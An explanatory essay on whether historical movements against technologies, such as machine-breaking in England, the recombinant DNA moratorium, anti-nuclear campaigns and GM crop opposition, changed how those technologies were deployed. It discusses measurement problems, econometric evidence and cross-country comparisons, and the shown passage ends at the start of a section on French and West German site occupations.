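# Which historical movements against a technology changed how it was deployed

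## Four movements, and what counts as changing deployment

A movement against a technology is an organised attempt to stop it, slow it down, or set terms for its use. Workers, residents, consumers and sometimes the inventors themselves have started such movements, which are older than the factory. In 1675, weavers in Spitalfields, London, spent four days breaking and burning new looms, the first major case of machine-breaking on record according to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in this history. *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* (DJangi, 2025) describes the campaign group PauseAI as heir to the English machine-breakers.

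People argue about whether these movements were right and whether they worked, that is, whether they changed how much a technology was used, where, by whom and under what rules. Most of the evidence on the second question comes from four cases.

English machine-breaking came in two large waves. The Luddites, textile workers who took their name from a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, broke machines between 1811 and 1816, mostly in the first two years. Stocking-makers around Nottingham attacked knitting frames, Yorkshire cloth-finishers shearing frames, and Lancashire crowds power looms. At least around Nottingham, they wanted better piece rates, apprenticed labour and cash wages, not the removal of the machines. When they broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell in November 1811, they smashed every wide frame, the type that let employers hire cheaper hands, and left the standard frames alone. They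 also petitioned and wrote to officials, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. In the second wave, the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines and demanded higher wages. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Joachim Voth, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019), put the number of riots at 3,000.

Scientists themselves began the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–75. Recombinant DNA is genetic material from different organisms that researchers join together and then copy inside bacteria. In a letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues (1974) asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. One type would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins;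 the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The signatories conceded they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped carry out the first cloning experiment a year earlier, so the people asking for restraint had a good deal to lose. That makes the case a test of whether self-restraint works like outside pressure.

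Campaigns against nuclear power spread through the industrial democracies from the early 1970s. Environmental organisations and residents near proposed sites wanted governments to cancel planned reactors and, in many places, to give up nuclear power entirely. Kolb compared 18 countries in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* and found that opponents used much the same tactics across them: site occupations, sabotage, lawsuits, mass demonstrations and signature drives. Their starting positions differed more, because opponents in Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had to prevent a first reactor, while in most of the other countries reactors had been running for years.

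Resistance to genetically modified (GM) crops, plants whose DNA breeders have altered in the laboratory, took hold in Europe in the late 1990s. Environmental and consumer groups wanted the crops kept out of fields and shops. Six governments banned GM maize and rapeseed that the European Union had already approved, according to USTR's *Agricultural Biotechnology*, a briefing by the American trade office that later fought the case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). FoodIngredientsFirst's *EU loses GM foods ruling* reports that the EU stopped approving new varieties in 1998 and resumed on a limited scale in May 2004. This suspension was a "de facto" moratorium, meaning that no law declared it, and a WTO panel had to establish that it existed, according to the case summary on InforMEA, a database of environmental law.

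### A scale of outcomes

Scholars of social movements have no agreed measure of what a movement achieves. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, gives the example of two studies of the American civil rights movement and equal employment law. One measured how many legislators sponsored the bills and found no influence of protest. The other measured how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong one. For technologies the thing to measure is deployment, and six outcomes cover most of what can happen to it:

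- No effect: people use the technology as they would have done anyway.
- Delay: the technology arrives later but ends up used as widely and in the same way. Protests in Somerset in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies, machines that spin many threads at once, out of widespread use there until the late 1780s, by Griffin's account.
- Stricter conditions: use goes ahead under rules that it would otherwise have escaped. After the DNA moratorium the US National Institutes of Health sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks and showers on exit.
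- Relocation: the installations go up somewhere else. A farmer who sells a threshing machine into a quieter parish has changed the map and left the national total where it was.
- Smaller scale: owners build fewer installations, permanently.
- Abandonment: use ends or never begins. Austria completed a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf in 1978, and voters in a referendum that year prevented it from starting.

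The last four count as lasting change only if the difference remains after the pressure ends. The concessions by Nottingham's hosiers did not meet this standard. A public meeting in March 1811 resolved to put piece rates back up, which calmed the stocking-makers for a while, but not every employer kept to this and later agreements, and the frame-breaking resumed.

A single case can also fit two categories on the list. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes a moratorium that everyone observed, which briefly delayed research, followed by guidelines in July 1976, which imposed stricter conditions. A place further down the list does not mean a more successful movement. A stocking-maker who wanted apprenticed labour on the frames would have counted stricter conditions as a victory, while an opponent of all nuclear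 power would have counted them as a defeat.

### Delay and lasting change on a curve

Delay is the hardest of these outcomes to recognise while it is happening, because it can look like a lasting reduction in scale. New techniques usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), a study of how American farmers took up a new type of maize seed, summarised such curves by three numbers: the starting date (origin), the speed (slope) and the final level (ceiling). A pure delay moves the origin, while a lasting reduction in scale lowers the ceiling. Suppose planners expect a new kind of plant to reach 100 installations in 20 years. Either change could leave the total below 100 in year 20.

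One standard formula for the curve is

N(t) = L / (1 + e^(−0.6(t − m)))

where N is the number of plants standing in year t, L is the ceiling and m is the year in which half the ceiling has been built. The planners expect L = 100 and m = 10. Now a movement forms and holds up the first sites. In one version it wins five years and nothing else, so L stays at 100 and m becomes 15. In the other the early hold-up is the same, but enough districts refuse permanently that only 50 plants will ever find a site: L = 50 and m = 13.85.

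| Year | Expected | Five-year delay | Lasting ceiling of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 95 | 50 | 33 |
| 20 | 100 | 95 | 49 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

In year 10, both versions have five plants where planners expected 50, so a campaigner could truthfully report 45 missing plants in either. By year 25, the shortfall is zero in one version and 50 in the other.

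On this curve the yearly growth rate is 0.6 × (1 − N/L), so the ceiling L slows growth noticeably only as N approaches it. With five plants standing, growth is about 57 per cent a year in the delayed version and 55 per cent in the capped one, a difference that one postponed order would hide. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in general, early data reveal the growth rate but very little about the ceiling, and that forecasts tend to be poor until the data run past the point where growth starts to slow. It also describes a family of curves on which the ceiling has no effect until the technology is halfway to it. On those curves, even perfect measurements could not distinguish a ceiling of 50 from one of 100 before the 25th plant. Verdicts on a movement from the first years of a technology therefore deserve little weight, whether they come from the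 movement's supporters or its opponents.

A delay still has an effect. In the example, it removes 500 plant-years of operation (100 plants for five years), which matters if each year of use does serious harm or good. The lower ceiling eventually removes 50 plant-years every year for as long as it lasts. A delay can also lead to a lower ceiling if costs rise or a competitor arrives during the delay.

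### The missing column

In real cases, nobody has the figures for the "expected" column, which show what would have happened without the movement. Researchers have to reconstruct them from plans, forecasts or comparisons with other places. Plans are often too optimistic, which is a problem for any measure that compares planned reactors with built ones. Comparisons mislead too, because technologies can arrive late or spread only partway in places where nobody has protested. Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their maize land with hybrid seed by 1936, but parts of Alabama didn't reach that share until after 1948. If Alabama had had a movement against hybrid seed, it could have claimed to have caused the 12-year delay. The share eventually reached nearly 100 per cent in the Corn Belt but levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent in the dry west of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota. Griliches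 explained most of these differences by how profitable hybrid seed was for seed companies and farmers.

Four rival causes come up again and again.

*Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress*, an online survey of such conflicts, names high cost as the main reason nuclear plants do not supply more of the world's energy. It also blames changing and complex regulation for driving up American costs. If protest helped to bring in that regulation, then some of the effect of cost is also an effect of the movement, and subtracting all of it would understate the movement's influence.

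Falling demand makes it hard to tell whether machine-breaking slowed the adoption of machines in England. Griffin notes that the big episodes coincided with financial crises in 1811 and 1826 and depressions in 1816 and 1830. Bad trade can lead workers to riot and also discourage owners from buying machines, so slow adoption after a riot might have nothing to do with the riot. Economic recovery also makes it harder to tell why machine-breaking stopped. Frame-breaking had mostly ended by December 1812, which EBSCO's account attributes to both vigorous suppression and better economic conditions.

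Accidents such as the reactor failures at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 turn people against a technology whether or not anyone is organising them. To account for this, Kolb analyses the years before Chernobyl separately from the reaction to it.

Competing industries may have their own reasons for wanting a technology kept out. Our World Is Not for Sale's *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed* reports that the governments challenging Europe's stop on GM approvals called it business protectionism, while the EU said it needed the time to gather data and revise its rules. An industry's resistance can also seem more effective than it was. The Horse Association of America, founded in 1919, lobbied officials and bankers against the tractor and mailed 250,000 personal letters a year. Tractors spread slowly, but the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attribute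 most of the delay to the Great Depression.

The deployment of a technology can also cause the movement against it. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found more riots where there were more threshing machines. Parishes that rioted therefore already differed from those that didn't before the riots began, so simply comparing them afterwards would mix the effect of the riots with the effect of whatever had brought the machines there.

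Some scholars have doubted for such reasons that protest caused the cuts in nuclear programmes. But the cuts may have had more than one cause. In what Kolb calls the joint-effect model, a movement changes policy only when there is also an outside opportunity, such as a split among political leaders. The change requires both, so neither is the sole cause.

No single method avoids these problems, and each kind of evidence on the four movements has different limits. Local statistics can measure the difference between places that saw unrest and similar places that did not, but they cannot easily distinguish machines that nobody bought from machines that were used nearby instead. Comparisons of countries show which political conditions go together with large cuts, though Kolb had ten hypotheses to test on eighteen countries, too few to separate them all. Project records show when each delay happened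 and what it cost, but not whether the owner would have cancelled anyway. Archives and memoirs show what the participants knew and feared at the time, but not what their colleagues would have done if the participants had kept quiet. Tracing a chain of events can connect a protest to a decision step by step in one place, but the same chain may not hold elsewhere. Comparisons across technologies can identify features that successful campaigns share, provided that the researcher has not picked only famous successes. Experiments, which randomly assign people to see one tactic or another, give the clearest evidence of cause, but they usually measure opinion, which is several steps removed from whether anyone builds the plant.

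## Local statistics: machine-breaking in England

The Captain Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830, and by the end of the year rioters had attacked 514 threshing machines. Courts and newspapers recorded where each incident took place, so researchers can compare nearly 10,000 parishes, most of which had no riots. Caprettini and Voth did this mainly to find out whether the machines had caused the riots. There is weaker evidence on whether the riots then kept machines out.

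Threshing means beating grain loose from its husk. Labourers did this by hand in winter with a hinged stick called a flail, and it earned them up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and broke down, but farmers bought more machines after 1810 as they became cheaper and more reliable. Caprettini and Voth estimate from contemporary descriptions of 27 machines that a worker with a horse-powered thresher threshed about five times as much wheat as a worker with a flail, and one with a water-powered thresher about ten times as much. The men these machines displaced had little other work before spring. In 574 parishes that answered an official survey in the early 1830s, unemployment averaged 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and the gap was about two points wider for each known machine.

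### Counting machines from farm sales

Nobody took a census of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth looked for them in newspaper advertisements. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, printed between January 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine", and found 549 usable notices from 466 parishes. Most offered a farm for sale or lease and listed a machine among its assets, as the *Sherborne Mercury* did in July 1829 for a farm at Ashprington in Devon. One came from a manufacturer, William Forge, who named his past customers. Caprettini and Voth also included the machines that inspectors had described in the *General Views of Agriculture*, a series of county surveys.

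Between 1830 and 1832, 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine had a riot, compared with 26.1 per cent of parishes with one or more.

The count misses most of the machines that existed. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement for one. Many places in the "no machine" group therefore had machines, so the true gap between the two groups was probably wider than the measured one.

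A gap of any size would not by itself show that machines caused riots. Perhaps farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or a third factor, such as large farms with many hired men, led to both machines and riots. To address this, Caprettini and Voth used what economists call an instrument, which is something that changes how many machines a parish has and can affect riots only through those machines. If riots vary with the instrument, the machines must be the link.

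The study used heavy clay soil as an instrumental variable for the adoption of threshing machines. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils, so parishes on heavy clay had less use for them. Parishes with only heavy soil had half as many recorded machines as parishes with none, and about half as many riots. Clay parishes were otherwise much like the rest. They spent similar amounts on poor relief, had similar shares of farm workers and were no quieter before 1830. The connection between soil and riots became clear only in 1830–32, once the machines had spread.

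The method fails if clay made villages calmer in some other way. Caprettini and Voth calculated that such a direct effect would have to account for about three-quarters of the link between soil and riots before their result lost statistical significance. That seems unlikely, given how similar the parishes were beforehand.

The study gives good evidence that threshing machines caused riots, but poor evidence of how many riots each one caused. A simple comparison gives a little under 0.4 extra riots for each recorded machine, while the clay method gives between 6.4 and 6.6. The larger estimate can't be taken literally, because the data contain about 600 machines and 3,000 riots, and at 6.4 riots each the machines would have caused more than 3,800. The estimate is probably too high because the advertisements undercount machines, so each recorded machine stands for several that nobody advertised.

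It also finds that the link between machines and riots was weaker near manufacturing towns, where a labourer without winter work could more easily leave for another job. Each recorded machine was associated with 0.17 more riots in the half of England and Wales nearer to a manufacturing town, and 0.54 more in the half further away. The effect was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, on which labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep. Most of the extra riots were fires, threatening letters and other protests rather than attacks on threshing machines.

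### Did the riots keep machines out?

The published paper has only suggestive evidence on whether unrest deterred farmers from adopting threshing machines. Before 1820, parishes with the machines had slightly fewer riots than other parishes, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Caprettini and Voth suggest that farmers may have been wary of buying machines in places where they expected violence.

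An earlier version of the study made much stronger claims. The abstract of Caprettini and Voth's discussion paper reported that technology adoption and patenting in the areas affected by the riots "slowed down for decades thereafter". According to the 2018 working paper, parishes nearer to attacked machines adopted fewer labour-saving machines between 1832 and 1853, and the shortfall for a parish at the average distance was about 22 per cent of the mean. These parishes also had about 31 per cent fewer inventors.

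This would be the most direct measurement anyone has made of how machine-breaking affected deployment, but it is missing from the article published in 2020 and from the December 2019 version, which runs to 63 pages with its appendix. The abstract still reported the slowdown in October 2019, after Caprettini and Voth had replaced the instrument used in the 2018 version with clay soils, so the change of instrument does not explain the omission. Lack of space is also a weak explanation, because the appendix covers the weather in 1830 and the productivity of water-powered threshers. They may have had less confidence in this result than in the others, and there are good reasons to.

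Rioters broke threshers in the parishes that had them, mostly in the wheat country of the south and east, and those parishes could have kept differing from the rest for the next 20 years even without a riot. Farmers there might have bought few new machines because many already had one, although replacing the wrecked ones would have increased purchases. Newspaper advertisements are also a poor guide to machine use after a riot, because a farmer who had watched a neighbour's hayricks burn might have kept his machine and left it out of the notice.

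Another difficulty is that local organisation could have caused both the riots and the shortfall in machines near them. Aidt, Leon and Satchell found that news of the riots travelled through personal and trade contacts, not along transport routes or through the mass media, and that local organisers did much to spread the riots. Labourers in a well-connected village were therefore more likely to riot in 1830. They may also have been better at keeping machines out in 1840, by refusing to work with them or by making life unpleasant for anyone who bought one.

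Machines may also have gone elsewhere. Suppose that without riots, farmers would have bought 100 machines in the parishes near the attacks and 100 in the parishes further away.

| | Near the attacks | Further away | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No riots | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 20 buyers give up | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| 10 machines go to quieter parishes | 90 | 110 | 200 |

In both lower rows, the parishes near the attacks end up with 20 fewer machines than the others, but the country loses a tenth of its machines in one row and none in the other. Comparing near and far parishes cannot distinguish these two cases. The same problem applies to the missing inventors, who could have moved to Birmingham and invented there.

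Historians working from other records reached a similar view of the threshing machine, which makes the 2018 result easier to believe. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale after 1830, and they judged the farm labourers the most effective machine-breakers of the century. The machines did eventually come back, and steam-driven threshers were common on English farms in the second half of the century. The riots therefore probably delayed the machines by perhaps two decades in the counties that rioted, but evidence for a lasting reduction is lacking.

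### A machine few people badly wanted

For two decades, unarmed labourers held up a machine that did the work of five men, partly because many of its owners did not much mind losing it. Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952) quotes a magistrates' clerk at Hindon in Wiltshire, who reported that where the mob had not reached the machines, farmers were putting them out in the open to be destroyed. Magistrates in many places advised farmers to stop using them, and the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, had to send a sharp reminder that the law protected machines like any other property.

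This is less surprising given the farmers' finances. Labour was cheap in winter, and the parish supported the unemployed out of a local tax that fell largely on farmers, so a farmer who saved on wages by using a threshing machine could lose some of the saving to higher taxes. Caprettini and Voth mention an Oxfordshire farmer of about 1850 who had so many spare workers that he had them dig his land with spades instead of ploughing it. In such a place a threshing machine saved its owner very little, and the risk of a burnt barn could easily be enough to deter him from using one.

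Hobsbawm argues that new machines were rarely an obvious bargain at first, and that many small employers disliked them as much as their workers did. Merchants and woollen manufacturers in Rossendale, Lancashire, passed resolutions against power looms some years before anyone smashed one there. Griliches found that profit explained most of the speed at which hybrid maize spread. If the same is true of other technologies, a movement should do best against one that is barely profitable, as the threshing machine was in 1830.

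Timing also mattered, usually to the workers' disadvantage. By Hobsbawm's account, employers tended to introduce machines when trade was good and jobs were plentiful. By the time a slump came, they had hired and trained people to run them, and although the hand workers could still break machines, employers no longer needed their labour. The threshers of 1830 were in a better position than most because the same men still did the rest of the work on the farm.

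### What the Luddites won and lost

No data on the Luddites of 1811–16 is comparable to the parish data on the Swing riots, and the evidence comes mainly from letters, trials and petitions. It suggests that results varied by trade, which makes sense because the frame-breakers of Nottingham and the cloth-finishers of Yorkshire wanted different things.

Hobsbawm argued that machine-breaking was often "collective bargaining by riot", and the Nottingham stocking-makers are his main example. Workers who had no legal union and no strike fund could stop production by breaking the equipment, which guaranteed that nobody else could take over the job. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained why this method suited the hosiery trade. The firm of J. and George Ray mostly employed men who owned their frames, so those men could simply stop work. Most other firms rented frames to knitters scattered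 across the villages, which gave the firms control over the men, and he thought frame-breaking was perhaps the most effective weapon against these firms.

Machine-breaking had won workers concessions before. Rioting miners in Northumberland burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and got a sizeable wage rise, and in 1765 they won the right to choose their employer when their yearly contract ended. West Country weavers ended the disputes of 1726–27 with something like a collective agreement. None of these workers were trying to get rid of a machine. The Lancashire crowds of 1778–80 did object to new equipment, but they spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which fitted in a cottage, and broke the larger ones built for factories.

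The Nottingham campaign had some success as a form of bargaining. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), writes that the attacks there died down early in 1812 partly because most hosiers had agreed to pay better prices and wages had risen by as much as two shillings a week. Like the agreement of March 1811, these gains did not last. The stocking-makers also sought to make their terms law through a bill to regulate the trade, but the House of Lords rejected it in July 1812, leaving the hosiers free to return to the old rates.

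Parliament was quicker to act against the machine-breakers. In March 1812 it made frame-breaking punishable by death instead of transportation to a penal colony. The government sent 12,000 troops into the disturbed counties, which Hobsbawm notes was a larger army than Wellington had taken to Portugal and Spain in 1808. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men for Luddite offences, including the murder of a mill-owner.

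Those men came from the Yorkshire campaign, which really was aimed at a machine. Croppers were skilled men who raised the nap of woollen cloth and cut it level with heavy hand shears. Gig mills mechanised the first job and shearing frames the second. Early in 1812 the croppers frightened many of the smaller owners around Huddersfield into giving up their frames. The larger ones held out, and in April armed guards at Rawfolds Mill drove off the biggest attack. England's industrialists went on buying machines, although Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France* describes them as "petrified" by the Luddites, and some surely were. According to figures from the time that Thompson cites, Yorkshire had 5 gig mills in 1806 and 72 in 1817, and the number of shears worked by machine rose from 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work by then and another 1,445 had only part-time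 work.

Without the attacks, the machines might have arrived a year or two sooner. But their number rose almost fifteenfold during the decade of the riots, which rules out a lasting effect. The contrast with threshing fits the argument about profit. A shearing frame replaced some of the best-paid men in the trade, and its owner sold to distant markets where he had to match his competitors' prices. He therefore stood to lose much more by giving it up than a Wiltshire farmer did by giving up a threshing machine.

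### Two wool districts, the same machines

Resistance delayed cloth machinery for longer in the West of England. Adrian Randall's *Before the Luddites* (1991) compares that region with Yorkshire in the decades up to 1809, when Parliament repealed the old laws that workers had been using against the machines. Both districts made woollen cloth and could buy the same equipment, but they organised the work differently.

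In Gloucestershire, Wiltshire and Somerset, a wealthy clothier owned the wool from start to finish and paid separate groups of workers to spin, weave and shear it. When he bought a spinning jenny, the spinners lost work and he kept the saving. In the West Riding of Yorkshire, thousands of small masters made cloth at home with their families. A jenny in the house, or a nearby mill that prepared wool for a fee, let these families make and sell more cloth. So Yorkshire adopted the early machines with little trouble, while crowds in the western counties fought them one after another and kept several out for years. Yorkshire workers resisted as fiercely only when machines reached the finishing stage, where Yorkshire too relied on hired specialists.

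Randall's explanation matches the threshing data on jobs near towns. People fought a machine when they bore the loss and had no other work to turn to, but accepted the same machine when they shared in the gain. Hobsbawm also notes that printers made little trouble over the power presses introduced after 1815, and that coal hewers, though as riotous as anyone, let mining methods change as long as their own position stayed the same.

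The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of resistance. It covers only two regions, and the western clothiers may have been slower to mechanise anyway, since they had plenty of cheap labour and made finer cloth, on which early machines worked less well. It is also hard to call the western workers successful, because their trade shrank over the following decades while Yorkshire's grew. Late mechanisation is unlikely to have helped, but the two districts also sold to different customers, and nobody has cleanly separated the causes. To the extent that the delay mattered, the western workers' resistance shifted mechanisation to Yorkshire, along with some of their own jobs.

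### The price, and the vote

Courts passed 252 death sentences on the labourers whose riots in 1830 delayed the spread of threshing machines. By Hobsbawm and Rudé's count, the authorities carried out 19 of these sentences and commuted most of the rest to transportation. In all, they transported 481 people to Australia. That is nearly one person for every threshing machine attacked in 1830, although many of the convicts had committed other offences, such as arson or demanding money with threats.

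Fear of punishment does not seem to have determined where the riots spread. Aidt and colleagues found that the information passing between villages was not about repression, which counts against the idea that parishes joined in after hearing that earlier rioters had gone unpunished. It also suggests that severe court sentences, most of which came later, did little to contain the first wave.

The riots may have had their largest effect on Parliament. Most of them fell between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, which allowed Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck to study their effect on the second election in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each English constituency and compared the count with the seats that supporters of parliamentary reform won in 1831. Reformers did better where more riots had occurred nearby. The new House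 of Commons then passed the Reform Act of 1832, which widened the vote and abolished many seats that a single patron controlled.

Few of the voters who moved towards reform probably sympathised with the rioters. Most were men of property who had seen violence at close range and decided that reform was safer than refusing it, so the result is compatible with modern experiments in which violence reduces public sympathy for a movement. Reform might have passed without the riots, since the campaign for it was already strong and had support among the political elite. The Act mostly benefited people other than the rioters, giving the vote to better-off householders and tenant farmers but not to labourers. Two years later the reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law that aimed to deny relief to able-bodied men unless they entered a workhouse, so a thresher without winter work could expect less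 help than in 1830.

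## Comparing countries: nuclear power programmes and their opponents

Parish records could not show whether a threshing machine that left one village turned up in the next. Counting all the nuclear reactors in a country mostly avoids this problem, because a plant that moves from one county to another stays in the total. Nuclear power also suits comparison because most industrial democracies planned in the early 1970s to build similar reactors but ended up with very different numbers of them. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue and Its Impact*, compared the share of electricity that eight West European countries planned in 1974 to get from nuclear power with the share they got in 1988. France planned 68 per cent and got 70, West Germany planned 47 and got 34, and Italy planned 43 and got none.

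Opponents campaigned in all of these countries, so the existence of a movement cannot explain the differences between them. Researchers have looked for explanations in political institutions, divisions among politicians, public opinion and, more recently, the coal and oil industries.

### Open and closed governments

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany and argued that a country's political institutions largely determine what protest can achieve there. For each country, he asked whether outsiders could get new demands into the decision process, for instance through small parties or an independent legislature, and whether the government could carry out its decisions or was obstructed by courts, regions and private companies.

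In his reading, Sweden's government was open to outsiders and able to act, so opponents' demands led to new policy. The United States was just as open, but its government had much less control over the outcome, and the nuclear programme stalled. West Germany's government gave outsiders little access but could not force its programme through either, which also led to stalemate. France's government was closed to outsiders and strong enough to keep building. Opponents who could get a hearing tended to use it, while those who could not were more likely to occupy building sites.

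Four countries are too few to test the scheme. Its two yes-or-no properties make four combinations, with one country in each, so anything else that set France apart would explain the French result equally well. In *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, Rucht re-examined three of the four countries in 1990 and judged the idea too simple to account for the variety of groups and tactics. Hilson, in *Critiquing Kitschelt*, re-examines Kitschelt's classification of lawsuits as a way of working within the system. Kolb adds that researchers kept returning to countries with strong movements, which made it almost impossible to find out whether a movement's strength mattered.

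### Counting reactors that nobody built

Kolb's 18 countries include several with weak anti-nuclear movements. To compare them, he measured how much of each country's nuclear programme had not been built, which he called the programme deviation.

The programme deviation is the share of a country's intended commercial reactors that were never built or were stopped during construction or operation. Reactors that ran and were later closed by their owners for purely technical or economic reasons count as built. The Netherlands had two small reactors running by 1973. Its government proposed three more in 1974, but a new coalition withdrew the plan in 1981. Three of the five intended reactors were therefore never built, a deviation of 60 per cent.

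| Programme deviation, 1973–86 | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg, Norway |
| 60% | Netherlands |
| 34–44% | Switzerland (44), United States (40), Spain (39), West Germany (34) |
| 8–25% | Italy (25), Finland (20), Sweden (8) |
| 0% | Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Japan |

Some earlier studies used a simpler measure, the share of a country's electricity that comes from nuclear power. This can mislead, because a low share may only mean that the country never wanted many reactors. Canada had built everything it planned, while Switzerland had dropped almost half of its programme. Yet nuclear plants supplied 12 per cent of Canada's electricity and 37 per cent of Switzerland's, so the simpler measure makes the Canadian movement look more successful.

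Comparing official forecasts with what utilities later built is better, but the result depends heavily on the year of the forecast. West Germany built exactly as much nuclear capacity as was forecast in 1974, but 32 per cent less than was forecast in 1977. The Netherlands fell 86 per cent short of the 1974 forecast and 67 per cent short of the 1977 one, but did not fall short of a third from 1982. The early forecasts did not include the expansion that many governments announced after the 1973 oil crisis, and forecasters had already allowed for the opposition in the later ones. Kolb avoided this problem by following each reactor project year by year in the trade press.

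His measure also has faults, because it is a percentage of programmes that differed greatly in size. Finland's 20 per cent represents one dropped reactor and four working ones, Ireland's 100 per cent represents one planned plant, and the American 40 per cent represents dozens of reactors.

A more serious fault is that Kolb counted planned reactors as prevented whatever the reason for their cancellation. American utilities cancelled many reactors because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Kolb replies that protest had helped to cause the delays and costs that made those reactors unattractive. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) gives this some support, linking pro-environmental politics in American states to higher building costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. Even so, "helped" could mean a large contribution or a small one.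 Kolb was also stricter with France, which scores zero because he attributes the small reduction in its national programme to surplus capacity. Yet the new president, François Mitterrand, cancelled the reactors at Plogoff in Brittany in 1981 after long and determined local resistance. In most countries, the scores are therefore upper limits on what the movements achieved, and they are partly a matter of judgement.

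### What went with the large cuts

Kolb then checked which features of a country went together with a large programme deviation. He used Kendall's tau-b, a coefficient that compares countries two at a time and measures how consistently the one that ranks higher on, say, elite conflict also ranks higher on programme deviation. A value of 1 means the two rankings always agree, and 0 means there is no relation. An asterisk marks values that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty.

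| | All 18 countries | 14 countries, without Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elite conflict | 0.63* | 0.59* |
| Anti-nuclear public opinion | 0.57* | 0.43* |
| Open political institutions | 0.11 | 0.51* |
| Movement strength | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Strength combined with open institutions | 0.30 | 0.56* |
| Dependence on imported energy | 0.02 | −0.27 |

Elite conflict has the highest value in both columns. Kolb scored it from 0, if the parties agreed that the country needed a lot of nuclear power, to 3, if at least one major party opposed new reactors or wanted to give up the existing ones. Only France scored 0.

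Kolb left four countries out of the second column because their opponents were trying to prevent a first reactor, and all four movements succeeded completely. In the other 14 countries, the average programme deviation was 26 per cent. He attributes the difference to sunk costs. A government that has not yet built anything loses only some planning work if it gives up nuclear power, while one with running reactors has money, jobs and its own reputation tied up in them.

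The same reasoning explains why open institutions matter only in the second column. Opponents are unlikely to change a committed government's mind, so the best they can do is obstruct the programme through the political system's veto points. Opponents in Denmark and Ireland did not need veto points because their governments gave way without them.

This seems to confirm Kitschelt, but he and Kolb mean different things by "open". Kitschelt classed West Germany as closed and Sweden as open. On Kolb's index, which can reach 12, West Germany scores 8 and Sweden 2. Kolb gave points for federalism, strong courts and a second chamber of parliament, most of which Kitschelt would have counted as signs that a government has trouble carrying out its decisions. Together, the two studies support a narrower claim than either author's wording suggests: once a country has reactors, opponents achieve more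 where several bodies can block the next one.

Kolb's comparison understates the effect of a movement's strength, because a government that gives in early never faces a large movement. Kolb rated France, West Germany, Switzerland and the United States as having the strongest movements, and none of these countries lost even half of its programme, while moderate movements in Denmark and Austria stopped the whole programme. But Kolb also notes that responsive politicians made site occupations unnecessary in Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands. With 14 countries, a coefficient of 0.37 is also compatible with a fairly large effect. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative chapter on Western Europe, makes the safer claim that neither a critical public nor sizeable protest is sufficient to change nuclear policy.

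The size of the elite-conflict effect is also doubtful. Kolb scored the countries himself from published histories, knowing how each programme had turned out. The top score also comes close to describing the outcome. In Spain the Socialist Party opposed the expansion of nuclear power, won the election of October 1982 and stopped construction of five plants, so the disagreement among the elite and the cut in the programme were nearly the same event. In Sweden, by contrast, disagreement between the parties over nuclear power brought down a government in 1978, but the country still built almost all of its reactors.

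The causes are also hard to separate, because the four countries that prevented a first reactor were also small and had hostile publics and divided politicians. Small size, at least, seems to be a coincidence, since its effect disappears when those four countries are left out.

Public opinion is also a problematic explanation because it may have followed policy rather than shaped it. Koopmans and Duyvendak looked at surveys from 1978 and 1987 that asked whether the risks of nuclear power were acceptable. In 1978 opponents outnumbered supporters by 12 points in Belgium and 2 points in France, while supporters led by 3 points in Denmark and 24 in Italy. If politicians had followed the public, Belgium and France should have cut their programmes and Italy should have gone ahead. By 1987 opponents led by 49 points in Denmark and 46 in Italy, while a majority in France was in favour. Koopmans and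 Duyvendak conclude that people came to see nuclear power as a problem where opponents had shown that something could be done about it, and got used to it elsewhere. Chernobyl explains much of the Italian figure, which is therefore weak evidence for this conclusion, but opinion in France and Belgium moved towards nuclear power despite the accident.

### Site occupations in France and West Germany

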